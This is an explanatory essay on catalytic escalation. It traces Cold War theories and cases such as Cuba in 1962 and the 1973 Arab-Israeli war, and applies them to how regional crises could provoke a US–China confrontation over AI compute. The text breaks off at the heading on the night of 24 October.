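# Catalytic escalation: how regional crises could draw the United States and China into an AI confrontation

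## What is catalytic escalation?

Catalytic escalation is the process by which a crisis between smaller states, or an act by a third party, brings great powers into confrontation with each other. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances. Confrontation, intended or not, includes threats, sanctions and sabotage as well as war. Catalytic escalation is therefore broader than the older Cold War idea of catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately causes a war between two nuclear powers.

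There is no shortage of possible catalysts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. They model the path from such a conflict to a war between great powers as a product of four terms:

R(conflict) × R(involvement) × R(escalation) × (1 − R(de-escalation))

The terms stand for how often regional conflicts occur, how often great powers then take opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often leaders fail to relieve the pressure. The product of all four is a frequency of great-power conflict, although the paper labels it a probability given a regional conflict. The probability for a single regional conflict is the product of the last three terms. To use invented figures, if great powers took opposite sides in a tenth of regional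 conflicts, pressure built up in a fifth of those, and leaders failed to relieve it in a twentieth of those, the probability would be one in a thousand per conflict. Across sixty independent regional conflicts, the chance of at least one great-power conflict would be about 6%.

A patron is a great power that arms or protects a smaller state, and the smaller state is its client. Some clients have a treaty that promises them help, while others receive arms and expect help without a formal promise. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. Allied compute means data centres in a partner state that a great power's firms or government run or use. Like a military base, allied compute puts something the patron values inside the client's borders and within range of the client's enemies. In March 2026, for example, Iran struck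 American-run data centres in the Gulf.

Suppose a missile hits a data centre in a small state. An American company runs the centre, the American military rents part of it, and the state's hostile neighbour buys its weapons from China. The strike could set Washington against Beijing in four ways, which differ in what each party wants.

### Deliberate provocation: catalytic war

In this case, someone outside the great-power rivalry wants the two powers to fight. The motive is much older than nuclear weapons. In 1791 Catherine the Great of Russia told her secretary that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs so that she would be free to act elsewhere.

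In the missile example, a third government or an armed group fired the missile, using Chinese parts and a launch site near the neighbour's border with China so that Washington would blame Beijing. This is a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's. It succeeds only if the provoker stays hidden and the Americans blame the wrong culprit and retaliate before investigators correct the mistake. The provoker also has to believe that it would gain from a war between two nuclear powers, which rules out most governments most of the time.

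Good attribution (finding out who carried out an attack), patience, or a convincing denial from Beijing would each defeat the scheme. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many strategists have dismissed the idea as unworkable, but argues that it is becoming a more accessible option for a hostile group than acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a "dirty bomb". In this version, the provocation has to be deliberate but the nuclear confrontation that follows can be an accident, so the provoker has less to plan than in the Cold War version.

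### A threat aimed at the patron: catalytic posture

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the term catalytic posture for a small nuclear power's strategy of threatening nuclear escalation so that a great power steps in on its behalf. The smaller power wants rescue, not a war between great powers, and that rescue may take the form of weapons, diplomatic pressure on its enemy or, at the extreme, troops. *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of Narang's book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*, contrasts this posture with assured retaliation, in which a state threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind, and asymmetric escalation, in which a state threatens to use nuclear weapons first against an invading army. A catalytic threat differs from both because it is meant for the great-power patron rather than the enemy.

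In this reading of the missile, the small state has a handful of nuclear warheads. Its neighbour has fired on it, and the small state's army is losing. Its crews move launchers into the open when American satellites are passing overhead. Fearing nuclear use, the United States sends warships and gives the neighbour an ultimatum. China, the neighbour's patron, then has to decide whether to let its client be humiliated.

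The posture depends on the patron noticing the signal and fearing nuclear use more than it fears involvement. Narang also argues that a state will choose the posture if it has a reliable patron, and critics have objected most strongly to this claim. Andrew Coe, reviewing Narang's book for McAllister and colleagues, pointed out that Narang counted South Africa as having a reliable patron while conceding that the chance of American help was barely above zero. Coe argued that China, France and India also had reliable patrons by such a loose standard.

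The reviewers also disagreed with Narang about whether the posture works. Narang found that it did little to deter attacks. Alexander Montgomery replied that the posture is meant to make the patron act and should be judged by that rather than by deterrence. By this test, he argued, Israel succeeded in the 1973 war, when it obtained fresh munitions from the United States. Montgomery's test seems the right one for catalytic escalation, because that escalation begins when the patron intervenes.

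A patron can defeat the strategy by staying away, or by intervening to restrain its client as well as the enemy. A client can also abandon the posture, as Pakistan did when it switched to asymmetric escalation in 1998, according to Narang's *Posturing for Peace?* (2009). A state without nuclear weapons cannot adopt the posture in Narang's sense, so the Gulf states that host American data centres would have to draw their patron in by other means.

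### Entrapment

Entrapment occurs when a patron's commitment to a client or ally pulls it into a conflict it did not want. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) contrasts this with abandonment, in which an ally leaves or withholds support. Easing one fear can worsen the other, because a patron's firm backing may encourage its client to take risks, while holding back may convince the client that it is on its own.

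A client may act recklessly because it assumes that help will come, or it may deliberately try to draw in a patron that it knows is reluctant. *How to entrap your protector* calls the deliberate form "classic entrapment", in which a weak state facing a threat to its existence puts itself where defeat is likely and makes standing aside politically damaging within the stronger state. Its example is the Crimean War. In 1853 the Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia, which had occupied two Ottoman provinces, and then sent a supply flotilla across the Black Sea against British advice. Russia sank all but one of the ships. British warships entered the Black Sea in January 1854, although no treaty obliged Britain to help. The Ottomans were weak, but they held the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and Britain was unwilling to let Russia control them.

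In the missile example, everyone knows that the neighbour fired. Washington would normally respond to one wrecked building with a protest and a demand for compensation. But the small state shells the launch sites, the neighbour invades, and American leaders have to fight or publicly let a partner fall. Chinese leaders may face the same choice over the neighbour. For this to happen, the client must care far more about the quarrel than the patron does, and the patron must believe that dropping its commitment would do it too much harm. A patron can protect itself by keeping treaty terms narrow, limiting the weapons it supplies, or telling the client early and plainly what it will not do.

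Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, analyse an extreme case called chain-ganging. When allies are roughly equal and depend on each other for survival, none can credibly threaten to sit out a war that another has started, so one reckless member drags in the rest. The standard example is Germany in 1914, which had to follow if Austria-Hungary marched because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Christensen and Snyder add that allies are bound more tightly when leaders believe that attackers have the advantage, since an ally might then fall before help arrives.

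They argue that two superpowers should escape this trap because neither depends on small allies for survival, and each can limit its commitment to a distant client to what is at stake there. They concede that Cold War leaders did not always do so. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (Tierney, 2011) rejects the theory more thoroughly, arguing that even the First World War does not fit it. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* describes a similar split over American alliances. Some strategists fear that reckless partners will drag the country into wars, while others think that Washington keeps its own interests in view and restrains its partners.

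Allied compute matters to this dispute because it could make losing a small client a serious setback for its patron. A single data centre would not have that effect, but a large share of the patron's compute might. Since data centres cannot move or hide, leaders could also easily conclude that the attacker has the advantage.

A patron can also draw its ally into a conflict. Peh and colleagues recall that in the late 1950s Japan feared being drawn into American conflicts with the Soviet Union and China because it hosted American bases. A state that hosts allied compute is in a similar position, because the neighbour may have fired the missile to hurt Washington, without any grievance against the host. The host can try to calm the crisis by arguing for restraint inside the alliance, seeking outside governments' support for de-escalation, and offering the adversary talks or economic relief,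 although its patron may see any of these as disloyalty.

### Inadvertent contact

A regional war can also cause an unintended clash between great powers just by bringing their forces close together. Kempkey and colleagues give Sudan as a current example, with six outside states involved in its war and Russian and American naval forces operating near each other.

Suppose the neighbour aimed the missile at an air base but hit the data centre. American aircraft attack the launchers and kill Chinese technicians who were servicing a radar beside them. A Chinese destroyer offshore switches on its targeting radar to protect the survivors, and an American captain thinks it is preparing to fire. This escalation involves no false flag, nuclear signal or promise to an ally.

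The danger arises when forces are within reach of each other, their actions are ambiguous, and there is too little time to ask what those actions mean. Distance reduces the danger, as do agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and a hotline that gets answered. Kempkey and colleagues attribute part of the superpowers' success in managing such risks during the Cold War to direct communication and to having hours to make decisions.

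A single crisis can involve more than one of these routes. In 1853, with its fleet at Istanbul, Britain worried about an accidental clash with Russia while its client was drawing it into the conflict. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one danger may not help with another, and may even make it worse. Better attribution exposes a false flag but does nothing about entrapment, where the culprit is already known. A firm promise of help may persuade a nuclear-armed client to keep its launchers in storage, but may tempt a different client to start a fight. Sending warships close enough to reassure a client also raises the risk of an accidental clash with the other side's ships.

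### The degrees of an AI confrontation

An AI confrontation occurs when the United States and China threaten, sabotage or attack each other's AI systems or compute, or use force over them. It can fall well short of war, so a regional crisis might cause one far more easily than it could cause the great-power war that Kempkey and colleagues model. The missile example could end at any of these degrees:

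| Degree | What the two governments do | In the missile example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Neither acts against the other over AI or compute | Washington bombs the neighbour's launch sites and Beijing protests |
| 1. Sanctions | One cuts the other off from chips, cloud services or money for AI, or threatens to | Washington bars the missile's Chinese supplier and its AI affiliates from buying American chips |
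| 2. Open threats | One warns that it will disable or strike the other's compute, or moves forces to back the warning | Washington says that a second hit will put Chinese-run data centres in the neighbour's territory at risk |
| 3. Covert sabotage | One secretly damages the other's data centres, chips, power supply or models | American hackers wreck the cooling system of one of those centres, and Washington denies it |
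| 4. Armed attack | One openly uses force against the other's compute, or their forces fight over it | American aircraft bomb the centre |

The degrees rank severity and are not a sequence, so a government may go straight to sabotage without first issuing a warning. A step counts as catalytic escalation only if the regional crisis caused it. Chip controls that Washington and Beijing would have imposed on each other anyway do not count. A third country's attack on American compute, however destructive, does not count either if China takes no part and neither government acts against the other in response. A naval clash between the United States and China that has no connection with AI is a great-power confrontation, but it is degree 0 on this scale.

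Degree 3 is the hardest to observe, because the saboteur denies responsibility and the victim may prefer to keep quiet. A crisis that appears from public evidence to have stopped at sanctions may therefore have gone further. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, relies chiefly on this degree, since states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

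## Why did Cold War strategists fear a war started by a third country?

By the end of 1960, four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. American strategists expected many more to follow and called this the Nth-country problem, where N was the eventual number of nuclear states. In a presidential debate that October, John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only China joined the four by then, but strategists in 1960 had to consider what many small nuclear states might do to the two large ones.

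In an essay on the hazards of the arms race, RAND Corporation strategist Herman Kahn (1960) listed five ways a nuclear war could start, in rough order of likelihood: accident, a contest of nerve in which neither side backs down, deliberate calculation, the escalation of a smaller crisis, and catalytic war. He wrote that people usually imagined a catalytic war being started by an ambitious country, ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world, that wanted the top two to destroy each other. He thought a desperate country was much more likely to start one. If India were losing a war with China, it might try anything to get the United States to attack China and the Soviet Union. If China were hard pressed over Taiwan, it might tell Moscow that it would attack the United States the next day, and that the Americans would hit the Soviet Union whether or not the Soviets joined in.

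The Chinese example works without any disguise, as long as the patron believes it will be blamed anyway. Kahn suggested that one might widen the definition to cover any use of military or diplomatic power to draw larger nations into a war. The First World War would then count as a catalytic war set off by Serbia and Austria. That definition would also cover many ordinary alliance wars, and it would no longer require the hidden provoker that made the idea distinctive.

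The same kind of provoker appeared two years later in Kahn's (1962) *Some Problems in the Near Future*, which listed ten dangers of a world with many nuclear states. Under the heading "Catalytic and Anonymous War", Kahn asked what a government should do if missiles from unidentified submarines destroyed two of its cities. Several countries might own such submarines. If one of them was the obvious suspect, a third country could attack more safely, because the victim would blame the suspect. Kahn also described the reverse case, in which a large power could stage a nuclear launch by a small one and use it as an excuse to disarm the small one by force. The same year, *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) examined the idea in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

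### Why one explosion might have been enough

A third country with a few bombs could not have destroyed either superpower. It could start a war between them only if their forces were so exposed that neither dared to wait before striking, and in the 1950s they were. Kahn recalled that the American bomber force had 18 bases in 1950 and normally kept its aircraft off alert, so they would have needed hours to take off. A handful of Soviet bombers might have destroyed most of them on the ground. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, attacked the belief that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other.

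Missiles made the problem easier to calculate. Kahn imagined 300 Soviet missiles attacking 50 American bomber bases, six for each base, with each missile having an even chance of working. A base would survive only if all six failed, which is one chance in 64. Kahn put the chance of losing every base at better than even. His figures actually give about 46%, and about an 82% chance that at most one base would survive.

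The economist Thomas Schelling explained how this exposure could turn a stray explosion into a war. Accidents do not cause wars, argued Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*; decisions do, and an accident or a piece of mischief can only prompt a decision. Leaders who see an explosion have to compare the war they would start with the worse war that may be coming if they hesitate. In a simplified form, let F be the loss they expect if they strike first, S the loss they expect if the enemy does, and p the probability they give to an enemy attack. If waiting costs nothing when the alarm is false, striking first looks better whenever

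p > F / S

Suppose, hypothetically, that leaders expect 30 million deaths if they strike first and 100 million if the enemy does. They will prefer to strike once they think an enemy attack is more than 30% likely. If both sides have forces that would survive a first strike, striking first no longer disarms the enemy. The expected deaths from striking first might then rise to 95 million, and leaders should wait unless they are at least 95% sure an attack is coming. A third country trying to provoke a war has to push the leaders' estimate over that threshold, which is far easier at 30% than at 95%.

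Each side also knows that the other is making the same comparison. An American president who thinks Soviet leaders are close to their threshold has to raise his own estimate of the likelihood of an attack, and they will then raise theirs. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. *Herman Kahn* (John Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of Kahn's writings, includes his warning that where both sides are vulnerable, even a minor crisis or accident may set off this fear. Military precautions taken after an alarm can then increase the fear. One side sends its bombers into the air to protect them, the other sees a possible attack and does the same, and each takes the other's move as confirmation that an attack is coming.

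Short warning times made the circle harder to break. Schelling pointed out that a force able to launch within fifteen minutes may deter an attacker, but whenever an alarm sounds, leaders must either launch and risk starting a war by mistake or wait and risk losing the force.

Even if the victim correctly identified who was responsible, war might still have followed. Kahn imagined an American submarine that accidentally fires missiles at the United States, and whose captain warns Washington before they land. The Americans know that Moscow is innocent. But Soviet observers may see the explosions and fear that the Americans will blame them, and the Americans may fear that the Soviets are about to act on that fear. Washington would therefore have only minutes to convince Moscow that the Americans knew the Soviets were not responsible.

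Most people met the idea of a war started by a third country through fiction. Schelling reviewed the novels of the time, including Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia. He called the scenario a caricature but complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how such a war might begin. The novels tended to skip the decision at each step, which is where he thought governments could intervene.

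### Allies as a trigger

A country that wanted to draw in a superpower could also announce its intention. Western Europe depended on an American promise to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet army invaded. By 1960 Soviet weapons could reach American cities, and some Europeans doubted that a president would risk New York to save Paris. A French or British nuclear force offered a response to this doubt, because its use could draw the United States into a nuclear war.

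According to this argument, if Soviet forces invaded Europe and Washington hesitated, French bombers would attack Soviet cities. Moscow could not be sure that the Americans had no part in the attack, and might hit American forces as well as France. Washington would foresee this and have a reason to strike before the Soviets did. Soviet leaders could anticipate this sequence, and so would not invade. The French general André Beaufre defended a version of this argument, in which an additional centre of nuclear decision made the risks of attacking Europe harder to calculate. The French threat resembles the catalytic posture that Narang later described, except that it was meant for Moscow as much as for Washington.

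The fear had some basis in deterrence theory. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, noted that a threat of retaliation may be more credible if the people with the strongest resolve hold both the weapons and the responsibility for using them. An invaded country would have more resolve to retaliate than an ally across an ocean. Kahn saw a similar effect in the American and British nuclear weapons already in Europe, although they were vulnerable to a Soviet attack. If Soviet forces destroyed the weapons, the damage to everything nearby might start a world war, but if they didn't, the Europeans might start one by using them.

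Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued against small national nuclear forces in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. He said that using such a force against a great power's cities would be suicide, while using it against military targets would barely affect the war. If the force was also vulnerable, and an enemy thought its owner might use it alone, the enemy would have good reason to destroy it first. Each new force would also encourage other countries to build their own. He called these forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". In the same speech, McNamara proposed that the United States try to spare Soviet cities in a nuclear war, to give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American ones. A French attack on Moscow would have wrecked that plan. A week later McNamara explained that he had not meant Britain,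 whose bombers operated together with the American force.

His point about military targets does not answer the trigger argument, because a force can trigger a war without being able to win it. The danger of pre-emption was a better objection while France and Britain relied on bombers, but missile submarines largely removed that danger, from 1968 for Britain and from the early 1970s for France. Submarines did not answer the charge of suicide, because a French president would still have had to fire knowing that the reply might destroy France.

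An ally's trigger has another weakness, which McNamara did not stress, in that it works only if Washington feels unable to stand aside. If American forces can survive an attack, a president can wait, tell Moscow that the United States did not fire, and ask it to leave American forces alone. Measures that protect the superpowers against an anonymous provoker therefore also make an ally's trigger less reliable. This may be one reason Europeans had mixed feelings about superpower efforts to calm crises. Kahn knew many people who opposed any dependable limit on escalation because they thought the fear of escalation kept the Soviets from smaller attacks.

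### Cuba, October 1962

Four months after McNamara's speech, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro urged his patron, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, towards nuclear war. Castro had accepted Soviet nuclear missiles that summer, and on 22 October Kennedy revealed that he knew of them and announced a naval blockade. Castro mobilised his army and expected the Americans to attack.

On the night of 26 October, Castro went to the Soviet embassy and wrote a letter to Khrushchev. He said the Americans would almost certainly attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely with an air strike against particular targets but possibly with a full invasion. If they invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them use nuclear weapons first. An invasion would be the moment to eliminate the danger for ever, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be".

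Khrushchev took this as advice to launch a nuclear first strike. He agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, and two days later he told Castro that such a strike would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned. Castro answered that he had proposed a strike only after an American invasion, not in the middle of the crisis. Even so, under his proposal a conventional invasion of Cuba would have led to a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States, and he thought an invasion possible within three days, though less likely than an air strike.

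Castro's Cuba came close to Kahn's desperate third nation, but Castro was open with Khrushchev and could not act alone, because Soviet troops controlled the nuclear warheads. Castro thought the survival of his revolution was at stake and wrote to Khrushchev as if Cubans would accept annihilation. Khrushchev valued Cuba, but not enough to lose the Soviet Union over it. The letter seems to have alarmed him and made him keener to settle, so Castro's pressure, if it had any effect, pushed him away from war.

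Events in Cuba came closer to causing a war. On the morning of 27 October, Cuban gunners began firing at low-flying American reconnaissance planes on Castro's orders. The U-2, a spy plane, flew at about 20 kilometres, too high for the Cuban guns but within range of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles on the island. When a U-2 crossed Cuba that morning, two Soviet generals, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, could not contact their commander and ordered a battery to fire without permission from Moscow. The missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

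Some of Kennedy's advisers read the attack as a deliberate Soviet escalation, and Khrushchev at first blamed the Cubans. Both were wrong, although everyone knew what kind of missile had hit the plane and where it had come from. Attributing such an attack requires knowing who gave the order as well as whose weapon it was, and wreckage helps only to identify the weapon. The Cuban firing that morning probably made the Soviet officers more willing to shoot, but no one in Havana or Moscow had planned the incident.

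Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, the United States would bomb the missile site responsible. When one was shot down, Kennedy decided to wait. American nuclear superiority allowed him to wait a day but did not require it, and several people in the room wanted to strike. The Cuban crisis supports Schelling's claim that wars need decisions, but it also suggests that secure forces are not enough to make leaders patient.

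### Why many thought the scheme unworkable

Kahn put catalytic war at the bottom of his list because he found it hard to believe that any government would take the enormous risks of provoking one. He also expected the superpowers to adopt slow-reacting forces "with a lot of stops in them", which would make it much harder, though not impossible, for an outsider to start a war.

The second reason depends mainly on technology. Schelling saw that underground silos, submarines and bombers kept in the air would let a government check where an explosion came from before it retaliated, and that its rival, knowing this, could be calmer too. By the late 1960s both superpowers had many such forces, and the conditions that had made an anonymous bomb so dangerous had largely gone. New technology could bring those conditions back by finding submarines or shortening the time available for a decision, which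 is partly why writers on AI have revived the idea of catalytic war. But even a government with secure forces may plan to launch on warning, or have a leader who will not wait.

Waiting is also of little use if investigators find nothing. In Kahn's submarine example, the provoker is safe if six countries could have fired the missiles, but the victim then has no clear target and may not retaliate against anyone. To start a war, the provoker needs the victim to confidently blame the wrong country. It must therefore act when one suspect stands out, such as during a superpower crisis, and copy that suspect's weapons well enough to survive an inquiry. Whether there is a convenient suspect depends largely on politics. Copying the weapons gets harder as scientists improve their analysis of radioactive debris, which can help identify where bomb material came from.

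The attack would also look suspiciously small. A superpower starting a nuclear war would try to destroy its rival's forces, and would gain nothing by hitting a city or two and leaving the rival thousands of weapons to retaliate with. Kahn thought an attack by a single aircraft was very unlikely to cause a war. A small arsenal therefore limits a provoker's ability to imitate a real first strike, but this limit weakens as the arsenal grows. Leaders are also harder to provoke if they have prepared in advance, as Brodie urged in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, to respond quite differently to a deliberate attack than to a conflict that grew out of an accident.

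Kahn's other reason, the risk to the provoker, is almost entirely political. Discovery could mean retaliation from two nuclear powers at once, and even an undiscovered provoker would suffer from the fallout and the collapse of trade. These risks should deter an ambitious country, which has good prospects to lose. They do less to deter a government that expects to be destroyed anyway, and Castro's letter shows that a government can reason this way. They may not deter a group with no territory. Kahn worried that if nuclear weapons ever went on sale for about $100,000, a dedicated middle-class person could save up for one. Governments have so far kept them off the market, but that depends on political decisions that could be reversed.

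The superpowers could also defeat a provoker by talking to each other. Schelling wanted them to be able to report an accident at once, ask the other side not to act, and admit observers who could confirm that nobody was preparing to attack. He thought whichever side stood down first would be exposed, so he proposed that they plan a joint timetable in advance. Washington and Moscow opened a direct teleprinter link in 1963. Such equipment is cheap, but its usefulness depends on whether each government believes the other. Admitting a rival's observers also carries a risk, because they may learn where potential targets are.

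Deliberate catalytic war therefore came to seem unlikely while the superpowers had secure forces and were willing to talk, but most strategists did not conclude that small countries were harmless. Brodie expected that a general war, if it came, would grow out of smaller conflicts over isolated, regional issues. Schwartz and Derber (1989), in *The Nuclear Seduction*, went further and treated nuclear danger as more a political problem than a technical one. On that view, a local war that mattered to both superpowers, and to which they had already committed weapons and prestige, could bring them into confrontation even if no client state tricked them into it.

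## How did the 1973 Middle East war lead to an American nuclear alert?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. On the night of 24 October, American forces around the world went to DEFCON 3, on a scale of military readiness that runs from 5 (normal) to 1 (war imminent). It was their highest readiness since the Cuban missile crisis. The officials who ordered the alert wanted to stop the Soviet Union from landing troops in Egypt. None of the governments involved had planned for the war to escalate that far.

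### A limited war with a diplomatic aim

In June 1967 Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. By 1973 the Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria, and the United States was arming Israel. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted Sinai back but knew his army could not retake it. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) explains that Sadat thought a war would make Washington intervene politically and get negotiations moving. He planned for his troops to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the east bank, protected by Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles.

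Sadat, a Soviet client, started the war to draw in the United States as a mediator. American analysts came close to working this out. An intelligence estimate of May 1973, released with the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), warned that Sadat might find it irresistible to fight in order to force the United States to act, but concluded that he would not attack because he would lose.

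The Soviet Union, Egypt's patron, had little say in Sadat's decision to go to war. Sadat had expelled most of his Soviet advisers in 1972, and he told Moscow of the coming war only three days ahead. At a summit in June 1973, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had kept President Richard Nixon up late to argue that war would come unless the superpowers pushed for talks. According to Quandt (2023), Brezhnev tried without success to warn against the war, then backed his clients once it began. He could have told Washington what he knew in October, but doing so would have meant betraying Egypt and Syria. The Soviets instead flew their families out, and American and Israeli intelligence noticed the evacuation but misread it.

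By the morning of 6 October, Israel knew that an attack was hours away. Its army chief, David Elazar, asked to strike first, but the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Israel had promised Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state and national security adviser, that it would not attack first, and Meir did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. Her restraint probably made it harder for Washington to refuse Israel later, since Israel had accepted a worse start to the war partly to satisfy the United States.

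### The rival airlifts

Egypt and Syria did far better than anyone in Washington expected. By 9 October Israel had lost 49 of its 250 combat aircraft and about 500 of its 1,800 tanks, according to figures its ambassador gave Kissinger. The Defense Department's official history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, shows how slowly American officials recognised this. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, suspected the Israelis of exaggerating. Kissinger wanted to give the Israelis a little help discreetly, so that they would owe him something when negotiations began, and he let Israeli airliners with painted-over markings collect supplies from an American base.

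On 8 October Schlesinger told colleagues that if the United States replaced Israel's losses, the Soviets might feel obliged to replace those of Egypt and Syria. If the Soviets were holding back, the United States might do better to hold back too. That remained possible for a day or two, until American intelligence reported on 10 October that the Soviets were sending 15 transport flights to Syria and 20 larger ones to Cairo. Soviet leaders had expected their clients to lose but wanted to prevent a rout, because a second humiliating defeat for Soviet weapons, this time by American ones, would damage Soviet prestige everywhere.

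Kissinger still hoped to hide American involvement by hiring civilian aircraft, but the airlines refused to fly weapons into a war. In the early hours of 13 October, Schlesinger ordered military transports to fly directly to Israel. Nixon then insisted on a full airlift, reasoning that the Arabs would blame him as much for three planes as for three hundred. The Americans flew 566 missions over 33 days and delivered 22,395 tons. Kissinger told the Pentagon to exceed the Soviet airlift by 25%.

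That instruction made the airlift a competition with Moscow. James Noyes, a Pentagon official, argued unsuccessfully that Washington should supply what Israel needed and stop comparing its tonnage with the Soviet Union's. Once each superpower measured its effort against the other's, battlefield needs no longer limited how much either sent. Arab oil producers cut output, and after Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid to Israel on 19 October, they stopped selling oil to the United States.

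### Did Israel ready nuclear weapons to force the airlift?

A well-known story attributes the American airlift to an Israeli nuclear threat. In 1976 *Time* magazine reported that Meir had let her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, activate Israel's nuclear weapons on the night of 8 October, and that technicians assembled 13 bombs over 78 hours. In his 1991 book *The Samson Option*, the journalist Seymour Hersh claimed that Israel's war cabinet also decided to arm missiles and eight aircraft, tell Washington, and demand an emergency airlift. Hersh called this nuclear blackmail. If he were right, it would be the clearest known case of a catalytic posture.

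Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) tested the story in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, a study for CNA, an American research centre. They spent almost a year searching government archives and interviewing participants, and found no document recording an Israeli alert. But one American official, William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on the National Security Council staff, said that between 7 and 9 October he saw a report, based on intercepted signals, that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho ballistic missiles. He assumed the missiles carried nuclear warheads because they were so inaccurate. He never heard the report discussed at a meeting, and Schlesinger, who should have received it, did not recall it.

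The most striking Israeli evidence came from Azarayahu Arnan, an aide to one of Meir's ministers, who was waiting outside her office on 7 October. His minister told him afterwards that, as a meeting broke up, Dayan had asked Meir to bring in the head of the atomic energy commission to discuss preparing a nuclear demonstration, so that it could take place within minutes if she ordered it. Two ministers objected strongly, and Meir refused. Shimon Peres, a founder of the nuclear programme, denied that anyone had readied the Jerichos and conceded only that there might have been an operational check.

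Colby and colleagues concluded that Israel probably readied some of its nuclear forces as a precaution, and that American intelligence probably noticed. They found no basis for the claim of blackmail and judged that the activity had no significant effect on American decisions. They could not establish who gave the order. Dayan may have acted without Meir's approval, and they accepted that he may have meant the activity as a signal to Washington even if his government did not.

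Their case against Hersh is strong, but its argument about timing is weak. They argue that the American decision on resupply came on 11 October, too long after Quandt's report for the report to have caused it. But Nixon had already agreed on 9 October to replace Israel's losses, a few hours after Kissinger and the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, spoke alone for five minutes without a note-taker. Both men later denied that Dinitz had made a nuclear threat, but both would have had reason to deny it if he had.

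A simpler explanation is that Kissinger learned of the 500 lost tanks at the same meeting. The blackmail story also doesn't fit what he did next. He spent four more days trying to keep American military aircraft out of the operation, which would have been a strange risk if he thought Israel might be about to use a nuclear weapon. Hersh and *Time* relied on unnamed sources, and Hersh wrote that a KH-11 satellite photographed the Israeli launchers, although the first KH-11 did not fly until December 1976.

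Israel may have sent a deliberate signal later in the war. Colby and colleagues mention reports that around 17 October Elazar placed a missile battery in the open, where Soviet satellites would see it, because Israel feared that Soviet-made Scud missiles in Egypt might carry nuclear warheads. Such a signal would have been meant for Moscow, and the American airlift was already under way by then.

The idea that Israel succeeded in 1973 with what Narang calls a catalytic posture is therefore somewhat overstated. The United States sent munitions mainly because Israel was losing equipment fast and the Soviets were resupplying its opponents. Israel's bomb probably played a smaller part. Quandt thought everyone in Washington understood what a desperate Israel might do, so the Israelis had no need to mention it.

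### Kissinger's signal and the trapped army

By the third week of October Israel was winning, and its troops had crossed to the west bank of the Suez Canal. Brezhnev invited Kissinger to Moscow, where they agreed on the text of a ceasefire. The UN Security Council adopted it as Resolution 338 on 22 October, and the fighting was to stop at 6:52 that evening. Nixon had instructed Kissinger to go beyond a ceasefire and agree with Brezhnev on a peace settlement that the two superpowers would impose together. Burr notes that the instruction shocked Kissinger and he did not follow it.

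Kissinger had meant to give the Israelis early notice of the deadline, but his messages from Moscow took four hours to reach them. To make up for the delay, he cabled that Washington would understand if they took slightly longer to stop. He went further after flying to Israel. The National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003), a collection of declassified papers released by the Washington research institute, includes the record of his talk with Meir. He told her that Washington would not protest violently if something happened during the night while he was in the air. When she said that Israel would not stop if the Egyptians did not, he replied, "Even if they do."

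Kissinger seems to have had a few hours in mind, but he never told Meir so. Israeli commanders thought they needed several days to cripple the Egyptian army and reach better lines. That night they launched a major attack and surrounded Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 soldiers and 200 tanks on the east bank. Kissinger would have lost nothing by setting a fixed limit of, say, six hours, and he would have had grounds to object the next morning. The Security Council called on both sides to return to their positions of 22 October, but Israel tightened its encirclement.

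Brezhnev protested to Nixon over the hotline. He knew that Kissinger had gone straight from Moscow to Israel and suspected, largely correctly, that Kissinger had authorised the offensive. Brezhnev had endorsed the ceasefire, and now Egypt, his client, faced disaster because of it. The airlift was Washington's best means of pressing Israel to stop, but on 24 October Kissinger and Schlesinger agreed to continue it.

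### The night of 24 October

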